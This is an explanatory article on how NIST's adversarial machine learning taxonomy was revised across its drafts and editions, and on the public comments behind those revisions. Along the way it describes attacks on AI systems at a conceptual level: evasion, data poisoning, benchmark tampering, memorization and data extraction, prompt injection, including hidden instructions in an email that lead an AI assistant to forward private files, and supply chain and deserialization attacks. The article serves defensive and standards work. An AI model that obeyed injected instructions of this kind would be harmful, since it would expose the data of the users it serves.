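# Public comments on the drafts of NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy (AI 100-2)

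## The report, its comment rounds and the surviving record

NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, is a US government report that names and classifies attacks on machine learning systems and the defences against them. Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the part of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and technical standards. The report has gone through two drafts and two published editions since 2019, and NIST took outside comments on both drafts and on the first edition. Very little of what the commenters wrote is public, which limits how far anyone can trace their effect on the text.

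### The attacks and the words for them

A machine learning system learns its behavior from data, so attackers can find ways to exploit it even when its code contains no mistakes. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of these attacks and of ways to withstand them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues write in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the latest edition of the report, that the attacks exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems".

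The 2023 draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), starts from three main types of attack. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. For example, an altered image can make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Poisoning usually happens earlier. Because developers scrape training data from the internet, an attacker can build a weakness into a model by planting material on the pages they scrape. A privacy attack targets information the model holds. A model trained on hospital records, for example, may reveal details about individual patients to someone who queries it in the right way. Oprea and Vassilev add that language models are more likely to leak information that occurs more often in their training data.

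Standards need agreed definitions of these terms. Suppose a standard requires vendors to test for "poisoning". If one vendor takes the word to cover only training data, and another includes tampering with the model itself, both can claim to comply after running quite different tests. NIST means the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, whose writers need to settle such questions once. The problem is worse because the taxonomy's readers include both security engineers and machine learning researchers, who use several of the same words differently, as the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in its comments on the first draft.

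Companies have their own reasons to want a common list. Cisco, which employs two of the 2025 edition's authors, argues that many security leaders see the danger of attacks on AI but have no process that covers the full range, and that a shared taxonomy aligns different regions. Cisco sells AI security products, so this is partly a sales argument, though a reasonable one. Government agencies also use the vocabulary. NIST cited the taxonomy as a resource in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

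The report is voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that it sets no legal standard and lacks the force of law, and the same disclaimer appears in the 2023 draft and the first published edition. The definitions could still matter a good deal if later standards or contracts borrow them, so a commenter who dislikes a definition has an interest in changing it before that happens.

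### Two drafts and two editions

The table gives the sequence. "E2023" and "E2025" are NIST's own labels for the two published editions.

| Text | Released | Authors' institutions | Comments | Thanks to outside commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft (NISTIR 8269) | 30 October 2019 | NIST, MITRE | 30 October to 16 December 2019 | None yet |
| 2023 draft of AI 100-2 | 8 March 2023 | NIST, Northeastern University | 8 March to 30 September 2023 | Agencies, universities and companies, by name |
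| E2023 | 4 January 2024 | NIST, Northeastern University, Robust Intelligence | Address for comments, no closing date | Yes, without names |
| E2025 | 24 March 2025 | NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, UK AI Security Institute | Contact address, no closing date | Yes, without names |

The first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), never became a finished report. The public had just under seven weeks to comment on it. An archived copy of the project page shows that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which produced the draft, was still "currently reviewing comments" in December 2020, a year after the comment period closed. NIST withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023, the day it released the replacement. None of the five people who wrote the 2019 draft is an author of the 2023 one.

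The second window lasted more than four times as long as the first. NIST (2023) said it wanted to engage with stakeholders over an extended period and invite contributions to an up-to-date taxonomy. It also asked commenters four questions, about new attacks, defences, trends and terms. Mitchell (2023), in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing 'adversarial machine learning'*, reported that the window closed on 2 October. NIST's editorial board approved E2023 on 2 January 2024, which left about three months to incorporate comments received on the last day.

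E2025 had no comparable comment period before publication. The front matter of E2023 has a "Submit Comments" line with the same email address used for the 2023 draft, so people could still send comments after publication. In E2025, Vassilev and colleagues thank those who commented "on the draft version of this paper", in wording close to that of E2023, but it is unclear which draft they mean.

### Where the submissions went

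Both drafts gave an email address for comments, and the 2019 draft also gave a postal address in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Both drafts and both later editions include a notice that all comments are "subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act" (FOIA), the law under which anyone can request records from a federal agency.

In that line, NIST warns commenters that it may have to release their emails if somebody asks, but it does not promise to publish them. A person who wants the submissions has to request them, and the agency can withhold whatever the act exempts, such as confidential business information. According to its open government plan, NIST answers these requests and keeps records for periods set by schedules that the National Archives approves. Whether the 2019 emails still exist may depend on which schedule covers them.

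As of December 2026, a search of NIST's pages for each of the texts had found no published collection of the comments. The current NCCoE page on the 2019 draft describes the taxonomy but lists no comments. The page for the 2023 draft gives the dates of the comment period, and its only supplemental material is a link to NIST's general AI resource centre. The page for E2025 records a corrected file in April 2025 and an error NIST identified that June, but includes no comments. A collection may still exist at an address the search did not reach, or in a file that NIST has never put online.

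NIST has handled other AI drafts differently. On 29 April 2024 it asked for comments on four documents it had written under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI: a risk management profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), a guide to secure software development for AI (SP 800-218A), a plan for work on international standards (AI 100-5) and an overview of ways to label synthetic content (AI 100-4). In the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, NIST (2024) said it would post all relevant comments received by the 2 June deadline on a public docket and on its own website, and would not accept any comment that came with a request for confidentiality.

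NIST then published the lists. Its page for the generative AI profile has some 80 entries, each with a submitter and a date of receipt. The submitters include Amazon, OpenAI, private individuals, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 states. The page for the standards plan has nearly 40 entries. The list for the software development guide, the closest of the four to the subject of AML, shows that the security firms HiddenLayer, Kaspersky and Protect AI all submitted comments, which NIST received on 2 June. No such list has turned up for AI 100-2, whose last formal comment window had closed only seven months before.

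NIST had been publishing comments on AI drafts for years before 2024, so it did not simply become more open that year. It posted the comments it received in 2020 on a draft about explainable AI, less than a year after the window on the first AML draft closed. NIST told commenters on the form for that round, which survives in Kwan's *Comment Template for First Public Draft*, that everything would become public "as-is, with no edits or redactions". Two years later it also published the comments on the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling the risks of AI. The contributors listed in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) include SEI, Google and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, all of which NIST also thanks by name in the 2023 AML draft. At least some of the same organisations were therefore willing to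 comment publicly on a related subject.

The gap is most likely due to a difference in procedure. The 2024 drafts had a Federal Register notice and a docket, which commit an agency to posting the comments it receives, whereas the AML drafts had only an email address for comments and a line about FOIA. NIST used a docket again for its 2026 questions about AI agents, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of the answers.

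### What the remaining evidence can show

Without a comment set, three kinds of evidence are left, and each has a different hole in it.

NIST's acknowledgments show that people commented, but only the 2023 draft names any of them. That draft came out on the day its own comment period opened, so the people it names had probably commented on the 2019 draft. The acknowledgments don't describe what anyone asked for, and they are weak evidence of how much the comments mattered. The 2023 draft, E2023 and E2025 all call the comments and suggested references "essential" to improving the document and to the future direction of the work, in nearly the same sentence. The praise may well be sincere, but the repeated wording suggests a customary courtesy more than a considered judgment of each round.

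Submissions that commenters published themselves supply details missing from the acknowledgments. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, for example, sets out the requests, the reasons for them and the passages of the draft at issue. It cannot show how NIST reacted. Self-published submissions also don't show what most commenters wanted, because organisations that post their comments tend to have a general argument they want others to read. Someone who emailed a list of corrected references would have little reason to put it on a blog.

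The third kind of evidence is the report's successive versions. Comparing them shows exactly what NIST added, dropped or redefined, but not why.

A change that matches an earlier comment was not necessarily made because of it. In the 2019 draft, Tabassi and colleagues arranged the field under attacks, defences and consequences. Oprea and Vassilev, the new authors, dropped that arrangement and sorted attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. SEI had urged NIST to pay more attention to adversaries' goals, and its comment may have prompted the change. But Tabassi and colleagues had already noted that other writers dealt with consequences under the heading of the adversary's intent, so Oprea and Vassilev could have taken the idea from the literature without reading the comments.

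Comments were one of several sources for the text. All three versions of AI 100-2 since 2023 also credit an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. Oprea and Vassilev found more than 5,000 references on AML from 2021 and 2022 alone. New co-authors joined for each published edition, first from a security company and then from government AI institutes, and they could contribute material directly. Commenters and authors were also reading the same papers and seeing the same products reach the market, so both might independently raise a new kind of attack at about the same time. NIST had asked in 2023 about new trends and terms, so it may already have been considering some of the changes that followed.

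Broad requests are especially poor evidence that comments influenced the report, because the report kept growing. The 2019 draft had 35 pages. In the three later texts, the glossary at the back begins on pages 62, 92 and 107, respectively. Any request to cover more ground would therefore appear to have succeeded, whatever NIST thought of it.

Influence counts as documented only where NIST itself links a change to a comment, for instance in a table that lists each comment with the agency's response. Without such a link, the strength of the evidence depends largely on how distinctive the request was. If a commenter proposed a definition that is hard to find in earlier literature, and the next version adopted it in similar words, coincidence is unlikely. If the commenter asked for something already widely discussed in the field, one can say only that the change is consistent with the request.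 Where NIST left a passage unchanged despite a request, it may have overlooked the comment, or considered it and disagreed.

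## The 2019 draft and the dispute over security terms

Tabassi and colleagues based the 2019 draft on existing surveys of the adversarial machine learning literature. They ran keyword searches, read more than a dozen surveys, and kept the most common themes and terms. This was a sensible way to learn how researchers used the terms, but most of the research concerned supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, usually to classify images. The Software Engineering Institute objected that a vocabulary drawn from such experiments would not serve people who have to protect working systems.

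### Attacks, defences and consequences

The draft's three-part layout follows NIST's general guide to risk assessment, under which an organisation identifies the threats it faces, its vulnerabilities and the harm that could result. Tabassi and colleagues recast threats as attacks, vulnerabilities as defences (or the lack of them) and harm as consequences.

The 2019 draft classified an attack by its target, its technique and the attacker's knowledge. The target might be a physical sensor, the digital data it produces or the model itself. While a model is being trained, an attacker can copy training data to build a substitute model for practice, or can poison the data or the learning algorithm. Once the model is trained, the attacker can try evasion or an "oracle" attack, which involves sending many inputs and studying the outputs to learn about the model or its training data. The attacker's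 knowledge ranged from seeing only inputs and outputs, in a "black box" attack, to knowing everything about the model, in a "white box" attack.

The draft also grouped defences by when the attack takes place. To counter poisoning, developers can remove training examples that raise the error rate. To counter evasion, they can add altered inputs with the correct labels to the training set, so the model learns to handle them. Tabassi and colleagues warned that defences often slow a system down or make it less accurate.

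The 2019 draft sorted the consequences of attacks into computer security's three traditional categories of integrity, availability and confidentiality violations. An integrity violation makes the model's output wrong or less confident, an availability violation makes the system too slow or otherwise unusable, and a confidentiality violation reveals something about the model or its data. The draft counted privacy violations as a kind of confidentiality violation. It separated consequences from the attacker's intent because the result also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted.

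A glossary of 104 terms took up nearly half of the draft. Where the surveys disagreed on a term, Tabassi and colleagues favoured recent, general and widely used definitions. Some entries needed more work. Gradient ascent, for example, searches for a function's maximum, but the glossary described it as a way to find a minimum.

### The commenters NIST named

In the 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev thank colleagues from nine organisations who "responded to our call and submitted comments". Four are US government bodies: the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The others are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), MIT, Georgia Tech, Google and SEI.

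The comments were on "the draft version of this paper", almost certainly the 2019 draft, because the 2023 comment period had only just opened. The 2023 text's publication history also lists the 2019 draft as the document it supersedes. SEI's published comments cite the 2019 draft by number and line, which confirms this for one of the nine. NIST could have shown some of the agencies an unpublished version, but "our call" would be an odd way to describe that.

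Five of the nine organizations are government bodies that do security, intelligence or police work. Oprea and Vassilev thank "colleagues from" these organizations without indicating whether those colleagues wrote on behalf of their employers, so the list can't be taken as evidence of an official intelligence view of AML terminology.

SEI dated its comments January 2020, some weeks after the deadline of 16 December 2019. It is unclear whether NIST extended the deadline, accepted the comments late, or received them on time, before SEI published them. The delay probably made no difference, because the NCCoE was still reviewing comments at the end of 2020 and NIST listed SEI among those it thanked.

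### One camera in two places

April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos wrote SEI's comments. They first asked NIST to adopt the idea of a security policy, a statement of what a particular system must protect. They argued that cybersecurity specialists agree a system can be secure only relative to some policy, not in general.

Their example is a single ML model used at two sites. The model counts the people in a video and can save a small image each time it counts someone. At the first site, it further protects a door that has a badge reader and a PIN pad. The policy is that nobody may enter without using both, and staff use the saved images to audit the system. At the second site, a pharmacy chain uses the model to count customers in line so that it can plan staffing and marketing. Its policy is that only authorised people may see the count and that customers' identities must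 be protected, so image saving has to be off.

Now suppose that the model tends to miss people in winter hats.

| What happens | At the door | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses people in ordinary winter hats | A security risk, because an intruder in a hat could follow an employee in | A robustness problem: counts from cold and warm regions are hard to compare |
| Someone wears a hat designed to fool the model | A security violation | Still only a robustness problem |
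| Someone switches on the image saving | Useful for audits | A security violation, because it exposes customers' identities |

A person who wears the designed hat in the shop is using an evasion technique from the research literature with hostile intent. SEI still would not call the result a security violation, because the shop's policy does not cover the accuracy of the count. Under Tabassi and colleagues' scheme, the hat would presumably be an evasion attack, and the missed person an integrity violation, in both places.

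One could object that the verdict on the shop depends on how SEI chose to write the policy. A manager who worried that a rival chain might send in people with such hats to wreck the staffing forecasts could add an accurate count to the policy, and wearing the hat would then violate it. SEI could accept this, since its point is that the owner has to decide what needs protection. A more awkward problem is that many owners never write a policy down. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which the three commenters wrote with a colleague later in 2020, addresses this by defining a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" lets an analyst judge a system by what its owner evidently expects of it, although analysts may disagree about what that is.

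Oprea and Vassilev did not adopt the idea in 2023. Their glossary has no entry for "security policy", and they sort attacks by their effect on availability, integrity and privacy, whatever the system is for. They do note, much as Tabassi and colleagues did in 2019, that the level of risk an organisation can accept depends heavily on the application.

SEI asked for more attention to adversaries' goals and listed "adversary goals and objectives" as a missing term. The 2023 taxonomy has a dimension called "attacker goals and objectives", but SEI meant something different by the term. It took its definition from the Diamond Model, a framework for analysing intrusions, in which goals are an adversary's social and political needs, such as earning money or gaining acceptance among hackers. The 2023 taxonomy's goals are availability breakdown, integrity violations and privacy compromise, which are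 nearly the same as what the 2019 draft called consequences.

The 2019 draft may itself have been a source for the new arrangement. Its glossary defines a threat model as the adversarial "goals, knowledge, and capabilities" that a system should withstand, and cites three surveys for the definition. Goals, knowledge and capabilities are also three of the four dimensions in the 2023 draft.

### The system around the model

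SEI also wanted NIST to look at the whole deployed system. The 2019 draft deals mainly with training and test data. SEI counted six sets of data in a working system: raw sensor data, training data, a test set for the model, another for the software built around it, live data, and benchmark data that operators use to check that the system still works.

Each of these gives an attacker something else to exploit. Without touching the model or its live inputs, someone who tampers with the benchmark data can make a working model appear to be failing, so that its owner wastes time and money retraining it. They can also make a failing model appear to work, so that people keep trusting bad intelligence.

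SEI thought that the false alarm would count as "confidence reduction" in the draft's terms and that the false reassurance had no label. But Tabassi and colleagues used "confidence reduction" for attacks that lower the model's own score for a prediction, such as its score for "stop sign" when it is shown a stop sign. An owner's loss of confidence in the model is different, so the draft probably had no good category for either attack, which strengthens SEI's case.

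SEI also argued that engineers sometimes build a secure system from vulnerable parts, for instance by processing sensor data carefully enough that a tampered sensor does no harm. They can also build an insecure system from secure parts, and no known method is guaranteed to prevent this. An organisation therefore can't use a taxonomy of attacks on models to determine how safe its system is, and SEI asked NIST to explain how AML should fit into the security of whole systems.

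Oprea and Vassilev declined this request, at least formally. They separate attacks through a model's public interface from attacks on the platform that runs it, and rule the platform attacks "out of scope" in a passage that NIST later reworded. Such an explicit exclusion looks deliberate, although they do not connect it with any comment.

The boundary is not strict in practice. Oprea and Vassilev include attackers who change a learning algorithm's source code, suppliers who hide malicious code in a model, and "rowhammer" attacks, which exploit faults in a computer's memory chips to extract secrets. They also describe attack detectors at industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from live operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining to teach the detector to miss a later attack. This example is close to SEI's concerns, since SEI had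 pointed out that operational models need frequent updating, but Oprea and Vassilev cite published research for the attack. Tampering with benchmark data still has no category in their taxonomy.

### Definitions written for classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Other ML systems predict numbers, group unlabelled data or learn by trial and error. SEI complained that many of the 2019 definitions fitted only classifiers, though the draft didn't say so. It wanted NIST to state which definitions applied to which systems, because people who ran other kinds might otherwise underestimate their risk. It called the precise terms for attacks on classifiers very useful and did not want them discarded.

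"Ensemble" was the easiest case. Tabassi and colleagues defined an ensemble as "a classification method using multiple classifiers" to improve robustness. SEI replied that an ensemble combines the predictions of several algorithms of any kind. Random forests, one of the most common ensembles, can predict either numbers or categories. In the 2023 glossary, Oprea and Vassilev define ensemble learning as an approach that "combines the predictions of several models" to improve performance.

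No other request from SEI matches the 2023 text so closely. The match is still weak evidence of influence, because SEI had presented its wording as the more common definition. Oprea and Vassilev also wrote a largely new glossary, with about half as many entries, and as experts they would probably have chosen the common definition anyway.

SEI had two objections to the 2019 entry for "poisoning", which begins by describing an attack that adds samples to the training data to increase misclassification. The first was that attackers can also poison unsupervised systems, which learn from unlabelled data, and that the definition gave such attacks no place in the taxonomy. SEI overstated this a little, since Tabassi and colleagues do mention injected samples that shift the boundary of an unsupervised model in their discussion of techniques. But the glossary entry was narrower than the text it was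 supposed to summarise. SEI's second objection was that network engineers already use the word for different attacks, such as DNS cache poisoning, which corrupts the stored records that computers use to find websites.

Oprea and Vassilev define poisoning attacks as attacks on machine learning "at training time" and state that data poisoning applies to all learning paradigms. That is the breadth SEI wanted, but the examples Oprea and Vassilev cite include a 2014 paper on poisoning attacks against systems that group malware into families, so the broader view was in the literature years before SEI commented. They kept "poisoning" as a general heading, with "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" as more specific terms.

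SEI had more questions about "adversarial example" than about any other term. The draft defined it as an input with a "small but intentionally worst-case perturbation" that makes a model give an incorrect answer. SEI asked whether the change has to be the worst possible, and by what measure, and whether an adversarial example can appear in the training data or only in the inputs to a finished model. SEI also thought that the draft implicitly limited the term to classifiers, and that this affected other entries. For example, an "attack detector" is a mechanism for spotting adversarial examples, so any limit on what counts as an adversarial example also limits what counts as an attack detector.

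The 2023 definition settles some of this. Oprea and Vassilev dropped "worst-case" and defined adversarial examples as modified inputs to a model that is already in use. But their definition is narrower on classification than the one SEI criticised. An "incorrect answer" could include a wrong number, whereas the new glossary entry requires "mis-classification". Their own examples don't all fit this definition well. In one, a speech-to-text system transcribes an altered sound recording as any text the attacker chooses, which is very different from sorting inputs into categories. If they considered SEI's comment on this term, they must have disagreed with it.

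### Security words with two meanings

SEI found that the 2019 draft conflicted with NIST's existing searchable glossary of the cybersecurity terms in its publications. SEI listed some twenty terms for NIST to add, replace or reconcile. It accepted that NIST could not match every glossary in use, since the international standards bodies and the US military have their own. A table mapping the AML terms onto NIST's existing definitions would have met SEI's request.

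For example, the 2019 draft used "attack" to mean a method. Security specialists would call that a tactic, technique or procedure, and SEI wanted to add a second sense of "attack" for an actual assault that violates a system's policy. SEI also preferred "adversary" to "attacker". NIST's definition of "attacker" elsewhere requires defenders to know what somebody intends, while its definition of "adversary" depends on whether the person lacks authorisation or is working to defeat the system's protections. Defenders set the authorisations and protections themselves, so they can know this.

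Oprea and Vassilev kept using both "attacker" and "adversary", sometimes in the same sentence, and their glossary defines neither. They departed further from SEI's comments on "privacy". SEI had questioned the 2019 draft's treatment of privacy as a type of confidentiality, because privacy is also a human right that countries interpret differently, and suggested that another word might be better. The 2023 draft replaces confidentiality with privacy as one of the attacker's three main goals. Privacy in this sense includes "model privacy", so copying the secret parameters of a company's model counts as a privacy attack even if the model holds no personal information.

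Oprea and Vassilev describe their terminology as "consistent with the literature on AML", though SEI had asked NIST to follow that literature less closely. They took their definitions of security, resilience and robustness from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In the earlier draft, Tabassi and colleagues had explained resilience and robustness using NIST's glossary of information security terms, so the later draft is further from the cybersecurity vocabulary on those two words.

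The mismatch can cause practical problems. US security rules may require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in a national database that NIST runs, according to Spring and colleagues. A flaw needs a standard identifier to enter the database. In 2020 an ordinary programming mistake in ML software could get one, but the system did not handle flaws in the learning algorithms themselves. Spring and colleagues also found no clear line of communication between the researchers who knew about those flaws and the people who ran the systems. A weakness could therefore be well known in the research literature and still be missing from the list that a government security team works through.

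## The 2023 draft and the addition of generative AI

The 2023 draft came out a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but most of it concerned models that classify or predict. E2023, published ten months later, had a full chapter on generative AI. It is unclear whether public comments led to this change. NIST spent most of those ten months collecting them, but none of the submissions has been found, and the change has other plausible explanations.

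### What NIST asked for

When NIST announced the draft by Oprea and Vassilev, it asked for comments on four topics:

- the latest attacks that threaten existing AI models
- the latest defences that are likely to last
- trends in AI that promise to transform industry or society, the vulnerabilities they bring, and possible defences
- new terminology that needs standardising

NIST said in the same announcement that it was accepting comments for more than six months so that outsiders could help keep the taxonomy current. This suited Oprea and Vassilev, who expected to update the report regularly as new attacks and defences appeared. But the draft would go out of date while people commented on it.

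All four of NIST's questions were about what was new. NIST did not ask whether the draft's existing definitions were right, which had been SEI's main concern in the previous round, though commenters could still raise it. The questions also make it harder to tell whether the comments influenced NIST. NIST was already looking for new attacks and trends in a year when chatbots were widely discussed, so it might have added generative AI whatever commenters said.

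### Generative AI in the draft

Oprea and Vassilev used one figure to classify attacks on every kind of system. It has three circles, for attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. The edge of each circle lists the capabilities an attacker needs, with the attacks attached to those capabilities. The only entry specific to generative models is memorization, which is under privacy and refers to extracting training data from a model.

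Language models also come up in the introduction, mostly as a privacy risk, because their training data inevitably includes some people's addresses and phone numbers. A short section on memorization describes how researchers measure it by planting invented strings, called canaries, in the training data and then trying to make the model reproduce them. Larger models tend to memorize more. Elsewhere the draft distinguishes generative models, which learn to produce examples like their training data, from discriminative models, which learn only the boundary between classes. Oprea and Vassilev did not use this distinction to sort the attacks.

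The draft discusses prompt injection in a section on chatbots just before the references. Oprea and Vassilev write that such attacks "have emerged as effective ways to trigger bad behaviour in the bot". They cite a September 2022 news item in *The Register*, a technology news site, whereas for most other attacks they cite research papers. The glossary defines prompt injections as malicious plain text instructions that make a generative system write about a topic its designers prohibited. This definition covers a user who talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice, but not someone who hides instructions in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant forwards private files.

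The figure also had no place for prompt injection. In the draft, an evasion attack slightly changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. A prompt injection can be a paragraph of plain English, and a chatbot's reply doesn't belong to a class. Oprea and Vassilev seem to have noticed the problem, because they warned that the harms from a hijacked chatbot "go beyond the traditional harms considered by AML". They thought that testing by human attackers and training on human feedback might help, and advised against using chatbots for tasks that require a high degree of trust in the answers.

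Robust Intelligence (2024), the security company whose staff helped write E2023, later described the earlier version as focused "solely" on predictive AI, which is a slight exaggeration.

### The missing submissions

As of December 2026, general web searches had found no comments on this draft published by the commenters themselves. The searches did not include the names of likely commenters, such as the trade groups BSA, ITI and the US Chamber of Commerce, the privacy organisation EPIC, the companies CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and the research nonprofit MITRE. A submission may therefore be available on one of their websites.

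The closest results were not submissions on the draft. A post titled *NIST Adversarial Machine Learning*, on the forum of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, repeated NIST's announcement, including its reference to a "2003 edition". EPIC (2024) sent NIST comments on generative AI, but they concerned three of the drafts NIST wrote under the 2023 executive order. EPIC wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks in NIST's risk management framework. That has some bearing on whether generative AI needs its own taxonomy, but EPIC wrote in June 2024, five months after E2023 had introduced one.

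People may also have made suggestions outside the formal process. In *The Evolved Adversarial ML Landscape*, an undated episode of The MLSecOps Podcast from the AI security company Protect AI, Vassilev discussed prompt injection and invited stakeholders to contribute to the taxonomy.

AI 100-2 E2023 names no commenters, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the nine organisations that NIST thanked in the draft commented again.

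### One taxonomy becomes two

The main differences between the two texts are as follows.

| | 2023 draft | E2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI system | One taxonomy for all | Predictive AI (PredAI) and generative AI (GenAI) |
| Dimensions | Learning method and stage; attacker's goals; capabilities; knowledge | The same four, plus type of system |
| Attacker's goals | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same three, plus abuse for GenAI |
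| Prompt injection | A brief mention and a glossary entry | Separate sections on direct and indirect attacks |
| Supply chain attacks | Brief mentions, mainly under model poisoning | A section under GenAI and another among the open challenges |
| Open and closed models | No section | A section of about a page |

The predictive part of E2023 is largely the old taxonomy under a new heading. It keeps the draft's sequence of evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks and is about as long as before. Memorization no longer has its own heading there, while the generative chapter has a section on data extraction.

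That chapter is about 15 pages long. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in something the system will read later, such as a web page. The threat is greater when a company uses retrieval-augmented generation, which connects a language model to the company's own documents so that the system can look up relevant passages before it answers. E2023's introduction warns that this may expose confidential company data, a risk the draft's introduction does not mention.

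Vassilev explained the split in an interview for *Attacks on AI*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange. People who talk about AI now mostly mean generative systems, Vassilev said, but security has to take account of two types. The split let the taxonomy cover prompt injection without forcing it into definitions written for classifiers. The categories can overlap, however. If a company uses a language model to filter spam from its email, the output is a prediction, but a spammer could attack the filter with a prompt injection.

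The new term "abuse violations" caused confusion almost immediately. On the day of publication, NIST described an abuse attack as putting incorrect information into a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs, in order to "repurpose the AI system's intended use". Five days later, Robust Intelligence described abuse as an attacker's goal of using a generative system to make harmful media or content that supports cyberattacks. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails just by typing a clever prompt is committing abuse by the company's description but not by NIST's, since nobody has tampered with a source. The layout of E2023 partly supports each reading. "Abuse violations" is a heading only under indirect prompt injection, which fits NIST's account, but the headings beside it are availability, integrity and privacy, which are all goals. NIST renamed the category in E2025.

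Supply chain attacks target the models, data and software that developers get from others. The draft already mentioned suppliers who put malicious code in a model, and recommended vetting outside components. E2023 adds a section on "deserialization" vulnerabilities, in which loading a saved model file runs code hidden in the file. It also adds a section on open and closed models, which covers the choice between letting anyone download a model and offering it only through a company's interface.

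NIST also reworded the passage on the platforms that run AI systems. In the draft, Oprea and Vassilev consider attacks on these platforms "to be out of scope". In E2023, they and their co-authors consider them "to be the scope of traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The report still excludes the attacks but now names the field that covers them. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a March presentation to a federal advisory board, Vassilev (2024) likewise listed platform flaws among the risks "dealt with in other standards". One of the two examples on the slide was a guide to secure software development for language models, marked "coming soon".

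In 2020, SEI asked NIST to explain how AML fits into the security of whole systems. The new wording comes a little closer to that but is still far from an explanation. The boundary is also no firmer than before, since a file that runs hidden code when someone opens it is a traditional cybersecurity problem, and E2023 covers it. The new wording may be an editor's work. The sentence before it also changed, from interfaces "that the model provides" to interfaces "that expose the model", and an editor could easily have made that change without a public comment.

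One edit made the introduction less accurate. The draft lists several separate failures of computer vision, including stop signs mistaken for speed limit signs and objects that disappeared from images. E2023 wrongly presents the second as a result of the first, stating that the mistaken stop signs "caused critical objects to disappear from images".

### Comments, research and two new authors

Commenters may well have asked for more on generative AI, but Oprea and Vassilev had already begun to consider it. They predicted in the draft that as chatbots spread, attackers would look for weaknesses in them and concerns about them would "come to the forefront". They had also noticed that the harms did not fit their categories, a gap that the abuse category later partly filled. A published comment that proposed "abuse violations" by name would be good evidence of commenters' influence, because the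 term is unusual, but none has turned up.

New research is another likely cause. The draft has 264 references and E2023 has at least 345, which shows that the authors kept reviewing the literature after the draft, though commenters may have supplied some of the additions, since E2023 thanks them for "suggested references". An author who followed the subject through 2023 would have had plenty of reason to write about prompt injection even if no commenter had asked for it.

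The third possible cause is the arrival of two new authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, who could have brought much of the material with them. Anderson was the company's chief technology officer. Post titles on the company's *The AI Security blog* show that it was working on the subjects of the new chapter while the comment window was open. It published "Prompt Injection Attack on GPT-4" on 31 March 2023 and a post on the security risks of open-source generative AI software two weeks later. In August it announced a partnership with MITRE on supply chain risks in open-source models.

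Neither NIST nor the company has said whether the two were invited to join or offered to. NIST called the publication "a collaboration among government, academia and industry" and named them as authors. Robust Intelligence said it had co-authored the update because the AI and cybersecurity communities needed to be well informed about the challenges. It is also unknown whether either of the two had submitted a comment first.

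Co-authorship gives an outside company much more direct influence over the text than commenting does. A commenter has to persuade the authors to act on a comment and may never hear back, while a co-author can draft the passage and argue for it during revisions. The public can see who the authors are and where they work, which is more than E2023 reveals about its commenters. But on who wrote what, E2023 says only that the authors "contributed equally to this work", so outsiders can't tell who wrote the generative AI chapter.

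Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in the result because it sold one product for finding risks in AI systems and another for enforcing guardrails on them. Its post about E2023 lists "deploying a real-time prompt injection detection solution" among the measures against direct attacks, which nearly describes the second product. The company also advertised both products in its *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, alongside the standards it had "helped co-develop" with NIST and others.

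There is little sign that the company's involvement made NIST more favourable to the industry's products. NIST announced E2023 with a warning that no foolproof defence exists and that developers and users should be wary of anyone who claims otherwise. Vassilev added that there were unsolved theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms, and that people who say differently "are selling snake oil." If the company had much influence, it was more likely over which attacks the new chapter covers and how it groups them. Even there the evidence is circumstantial, because the draft already included prompt injection and supply chain attacks before Fordyce and Anderson joined.

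## The 2025 revision and later comments

NIST published E2025 in March 2025, less than fifteen months after E2023. It adds material on generative AI and a numbered index of attacks, and renames several categories. No commenter is known to have requested any of these changes. In 2026 NIST collected many public comments on a related subject, the security of AI agents, but it had not asked those commenters about the taxonomy.

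### An edition with no draft of its own

The 2023 draft has its own page on NIST's website, marked "Initial Public Draft", with a closing date for comments. Searches have found no such page for the revision, although Vassilev and colleagues thank people for comments on a "draft version".

The sentence may be left over from E2023, where it referred to the 2023 draft. If so, it is not evidence that anyone commented on the revision. However, E2023 thanked those who "responded to our call", and E2025 omits those words, which would fit a revision for which NIST made no call. "Draft" could also mean E2023 itself, since a NIST bulletin about the new edition said NIST had now "finalized" the guidelines it published in January 2024, as if they had been provisional. Or NIST may have shown an unpublished draft to selected reviewers.

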